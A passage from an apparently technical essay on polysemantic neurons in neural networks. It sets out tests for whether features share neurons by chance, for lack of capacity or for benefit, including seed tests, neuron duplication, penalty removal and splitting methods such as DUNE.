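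If the same pairs of features shared neurons across seeds, that would be evidence against chance, but it wouldn't show that the network lacks room. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can share them because they almost never occur together. The days of the week may share them because the network needs to represent their order and cycle. Both reasons depend on the data, which stay the same when the seed changes, so related features could share dimensions in every run even if the layer had room to spare.

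Their example of structured sharing has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. To describe such arrangements, they use the matrix

F = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

whose entry in row k and column l is the sum of wᵢₖwᵢₗ over all features. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the features' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. In the example, they are 3/2 for each of the two axes in the plane and 2 for the coin axis. Dividing a feature's squared length, here 1, by the eigenvalue of its own axes gives its capacity, which is 2/3 for rock and 1/2 for heads.

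Rotating the layer doesn't change the eigenvalues, so researchers could use them to compare runs without matching individual neurons. But researchers can't tell from these eigenvalues, or from those that Marshall and Kirchner measured, whether neurons are mixed.

A more precise seed test would change the initial weights and the order of the training examples separately. If chance at initialization determines which features share a neuron, the pairs should change with the initial weights but mostly stay the same under a new order. If random variation during training determines the pairs, a new order should change them too. If mixing particular features helps the network, the pairs should stay the same under both changes. One could also swap the initial weights connecting a feature to two neurons before training and check whether the feature ends up on the other neuron.

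### Following neurons through training

Saved copies of a model from different points in training can show when mixing begins. If chance collisions cause the mixing, the initial weights should help predict which features will later share a neuron.

Word detectors may develop differently. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) describes features tied to a single token with several meanings. Early in training, these features respond to the token whatever it means, but some later respond only to its most prominent meaning. One such token can mean either "solid" or "company", as "firm" does.

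Some apparent mixing can disappear as a model learns to use context, so the age of a checkpoint matters when comparing models. But this work tracks features rather than single neurons, and a neuron can stay mixed while its features become more specific.

Changing the learning rate, as Jermyn and colleagues did, tests more directly whether training has stopped at an avoidable mixed solution.

### Removing the penalty

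Removing the cause of a collision doesn't necessarily produce neurons that each represent one feature. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* pointed out that even without the L1 penalty, features that never occur together can share a neuron without raising the loss, and expected a network trained without the penalty to have even more mixed neurons. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature. But the layer would no longer have a privileged basis, they added, so they suggested looking at the angles between feature directions instead of at single neurons.

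A calculation for the toy model, which is not in the exchange, suggests a test that uses those angles. Suppose features i and j have collided on neuron 1, with weights of 1 and −1, and sometimes occur together. As we saw earlier, the penalty can hold such a collision in place. Now switch the penalty off late in training, and let both features gain a weight ε on an unused neuron while their directions keep a length of 1. When both features are present, the squared error is

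2(1 − 2ε²)²

This falls steadily from 2 to 0 as ε grows from 0 to 0.71, and inputs with only one of the features cause no error along the way. So once a little noise has started the move, training can continue it without crossing a barrier.

The features end up along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They no longer collide, and the angle between them has fallen from 180 to 90 degrees, which shows that the layer had room for both. But there are now two mixed neurons instead of one, as in the rotated example with Korean text and car fronts, so someone who only counted mixed neurons would conclude that removing the penalty had made things worse.

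### Duplicating a mixed neuron

Lecomte and colleagues propose a way to separate features that share a neuron by chance. Their method copies the neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same total. It then adds a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continues training for a few steps. They hope that each copy will take over one of the features, but they report no experiment.

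Their toy model suggests that this would work about half the time (again, the calculation is not in the post). Because the model reads and writes features with the same weights, each copy gets the original weights divided by √2. Feature i then has a weight of about 0.71 on both copies, and feature j about −0.71. The L1 penalty widens any gap between the magnitudes of a feature's two weights, so each feature settles on the copy where noise has made its weight larger in magnitude. The features don't influence each other if they never occur together, since their directions stay more than 90 degrees apart.

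With independent noise, the two features have a 50% chance of settling on different copies. Otherwise they share one copy again and the other copy goes unused. Repeating the procedure on the neurons that are still mixed would leave about a quarter of the original neurons mixed after two rounds and about 3% after five.

Duplicating a mixed neuron also gives the layer an extra neuron, which could let features separate even if they had shared a neuron for lack of room. Successful separation therefore wouldn't prove that the features had collided by chance. Writing the copy over an idle neuron would avoid this problem by keeping the width the same. The toy network with 256 features and 256 neurons has about 64 mixed neurons and 64 idle ones, enough to separate every pair. If the features then separate without raising the loss, the layer already had room for them.

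This version needs two controls. The researcher should first remove the idle neuron and check that the loss stays the same, to confirm that it is idle. The researcher should also train a second copy of the network for the same number of extra steps without the duplication, in case further training alone separates the features.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Other methods split a neuron without retraining the network, using the fact that different neurons in the previous layer may drive a mixed neuron's different responses. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to ResNet-50, an image classifier. A channel in such a network consists of copies of one neuron, one at each position in the image.

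The test for polysemanticity first selects channels that matter for at least two classes of image. A channel matters for a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score in at least 75% of that class's training images. For each class, the test then calculates how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to the selected channel. The selected channel counts as polysemantic if the lists of contributions for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Channel 1660, for example, responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and its two lists have a similarity of 0.47.

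Three new channels replace the old one. For example, suppose the old channel computes 2a + 3b + c, where a comes from a clock detector, b from a cauliflower detector and c from a channel that serves both. The first new channel computes 2a + c and the second computes 3b + c. Adding these counts c twice, so the third channel computes c and the network subtracts it, which gives 2a + 3b + c again.

Across all channels that met the definition, the new channels responded to their own class at 114% and 125% of the original strength. Their average response to the other class was slightly negative, between −9% and −21%.

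Bağcı and colleagues developed DUNE, a version that needs no class labels. It takes the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, groups them by the contributions from the previous layer, and creates one new subunit for each group. It divides shared weights equally among the subunits, so the example would become 2a + c/2 and 3b + c/2, with no third channel. They tested DUNE on DINOv2, a vision model, and compared it with other methods that split activations into cleaner units.

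| Units | Similarity of the strongest inputs | How well one concept predicts the activation | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |

The second score covers the full range of activations, so the improvement doesn't depend only on top examples. The subunits were also useful for editing a model that writes image captions. Suppressing the subunits that supported "cake" removed cakes from the captions and preserved more of the other content than similar edits to the original neurons did.

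PURE, a method that Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024, also groups a neuron's responses by their upstream causes. According to Bağcı and colleagues, PURE leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't create separate neurons to inspect or edit.

### Why a successful split does not identify the cause

These methods can split a mixed neuron regardless of why it is mixed, because a weighted sum can always be divided into parts that add up to the original. In the earlier network that multiplies x and y, for example, some neurons have to respond to x + y, but splitting them into x and y would still reproduce the original sum exactly.

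The split is also exact only because the parts are added back together before any activation function. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b), with a = 3 and b = 2. Its parts, 3 and −2, add up to the correct value, 1. If each part had its own ReLU, the total would be 3. The later layers still receive the mixed signal, so perfect accuracy after the split doesn't show that the network could have worked with clean neurons.

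A split can divide a single concept. A neuron for pets might receive separate inputs from a dog detector and a cat detector. Its two lists of contributions would have little in common, so the method would classify it as polysemantic and split it into dogs and cats. Hesse and colleagues guard against this by comparing class names in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Nearly all the pairs of classes below their threshold of 0.5 were only distantly related, but the channel may still respond to related parts of the images.

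The opposite error occurs when neurons in the previous layer are already mixed. If a neuron gets its input for both clocks and cauliflowers from the same upstream neuron, the two lists of contributions are identical and the method can't separate them. Failing to split a neuron therefore doesn't show that it responds to only one feature, because the mixing may have begun in an earlier layer.

The DINOv2 result also provides little evidence about crowding. The layer has 768 neurons with 3,072 inputs, which suggests that it is the output of a transformer block. Such an output normally has no privileged basis, so there would be little reason to expect clean neurons there.

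### What separation costs

Separating features without adding neurons should reduce performance if they share neurons for lack of room, but not if they share by chance.

The accuracies in the table don't settle this. The basic autoencoder lost almost seven percentage points because it reconstructed the activations imperfectly, which would reduce accuracy even if clean neurons themselves did not. DUNE lost no accuracy because its subunits add up to the original activations by design. It also needs more weights. With eight subunits per neuron, this layer would grow from about 2.4 million weights to 19 million.

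Clean neurons can be easier to use in a trained model. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers on GPT-2's activations to distinguish a word's meanings. The classifiers were 88.3% accurate with all neurons, 89.8% with only the quarter that best distinguished the meanings, and 83.6% with neurons that responded alike to both meanings. When they edited facts about one meaning of a word, the edits were slightly more selective if they changed only the neurons that distinguished meanings (0.540 against 0.519 on their score).

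These are benefits for the person using the neurons. They don't show that GPT-2 would predict text equally well if all its neurons were clean, because the rest of the network still relied on the mixed ones.

Other researchers have tried to improve performance by suppressing monosemantic neurons, on the grounds that these become scarcer as models grow. They first did this when fine-tuning small models such as BERT, and later when pretraining Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. But this scarcity doesn't show that monosemantic neurons are harmful, since large models differ from small ones in many other ways. Even if suppression improved performance, the extra constraint might help in some other way, such as by reducing overfitting.

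A fairer test of how much clean neurons reduce performance would be to train pairs of networks with the same data, width and amount of computation, and encourage clean neurons in only one of each pair. Bricken and colleagues' unsuccessful attempts to build language models with clean neurons suggest that the reduction is substantial, but they don't show how much of it comes from a shortage of neurons and how much from cross-entropy loss.

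### An order for the tests

For a single model, it makes sense to start with tests that don't require training. A researcher can examine a neuron's weak responses as well as its strong ones and look for a shared word or concept that predicts its responses to new inputs. If there is one, the neuron is not really mixed and the other explanations are unnecessary.

Removing neurons can support this check. Ait Hou and Hwa took 142 GPT-2 neurons that favored one meaning of a word and replaced each neuron's activation with its average. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.62 for that meaning and by 0.10 for the other. When they did the same to neurons that responded alike to both meanings, perplexity changed by −0.07 and 0.17. But removing random neurons changed it by −0.64 and −0.32, so small differences in this test mean little.

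If the neuron still looks mixed, the next step is to compare the upstream contributions to its different responses. Identical contributions would rule out a collision that began at this neuron, so the researcher would next examine the previous layer. If the contributions differ, the researcher can overwrite an idle neuron with a copy of this one and continue training. If the two copies take on different responses and stay that way without raising the loss, that would rule out lack of capacity as the reason for the mixing and make it unlikely that the mixing helped reduce the loss. If the copies stay mixed, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have failed to find a solution that separates them.

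The next step is to retrain the model, or preferably a small model of the same type, with new initial weights but the same order of examples. This would show whether the same features share neurons again. If they often do, that would rule out chance at initialization. If the pairs change, combining those features probably has no particular benefit, but chance or lack of room could still be the cause. Training at a range of learning rates can then separate these two causes from a poor training path. If the amount of mixing changes greatly while the loss stays the same, much of the mixing was avoidable.

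Removing the penalty or noise can also remove the layer's privileged basis, so these tests should come first. If the layer keeps its basis and the mixing persists after further training, the penalty or noise was not maintaining the mixing, although it may have caused it.

Testing greater width takes the most compute and requires a task with a fixed number of features. If mixed neurons remain when there are clearly more neurons than features, a shortage of neurons cannot be the only cause. If the number of mixed neurons then halves each time the width doubles, chance collisions are the best candidate. If it stays constant, chance collisions are not the main cause, and the next causes to check are an advantage in mixing features or a training problem that extra neurons don't solve.
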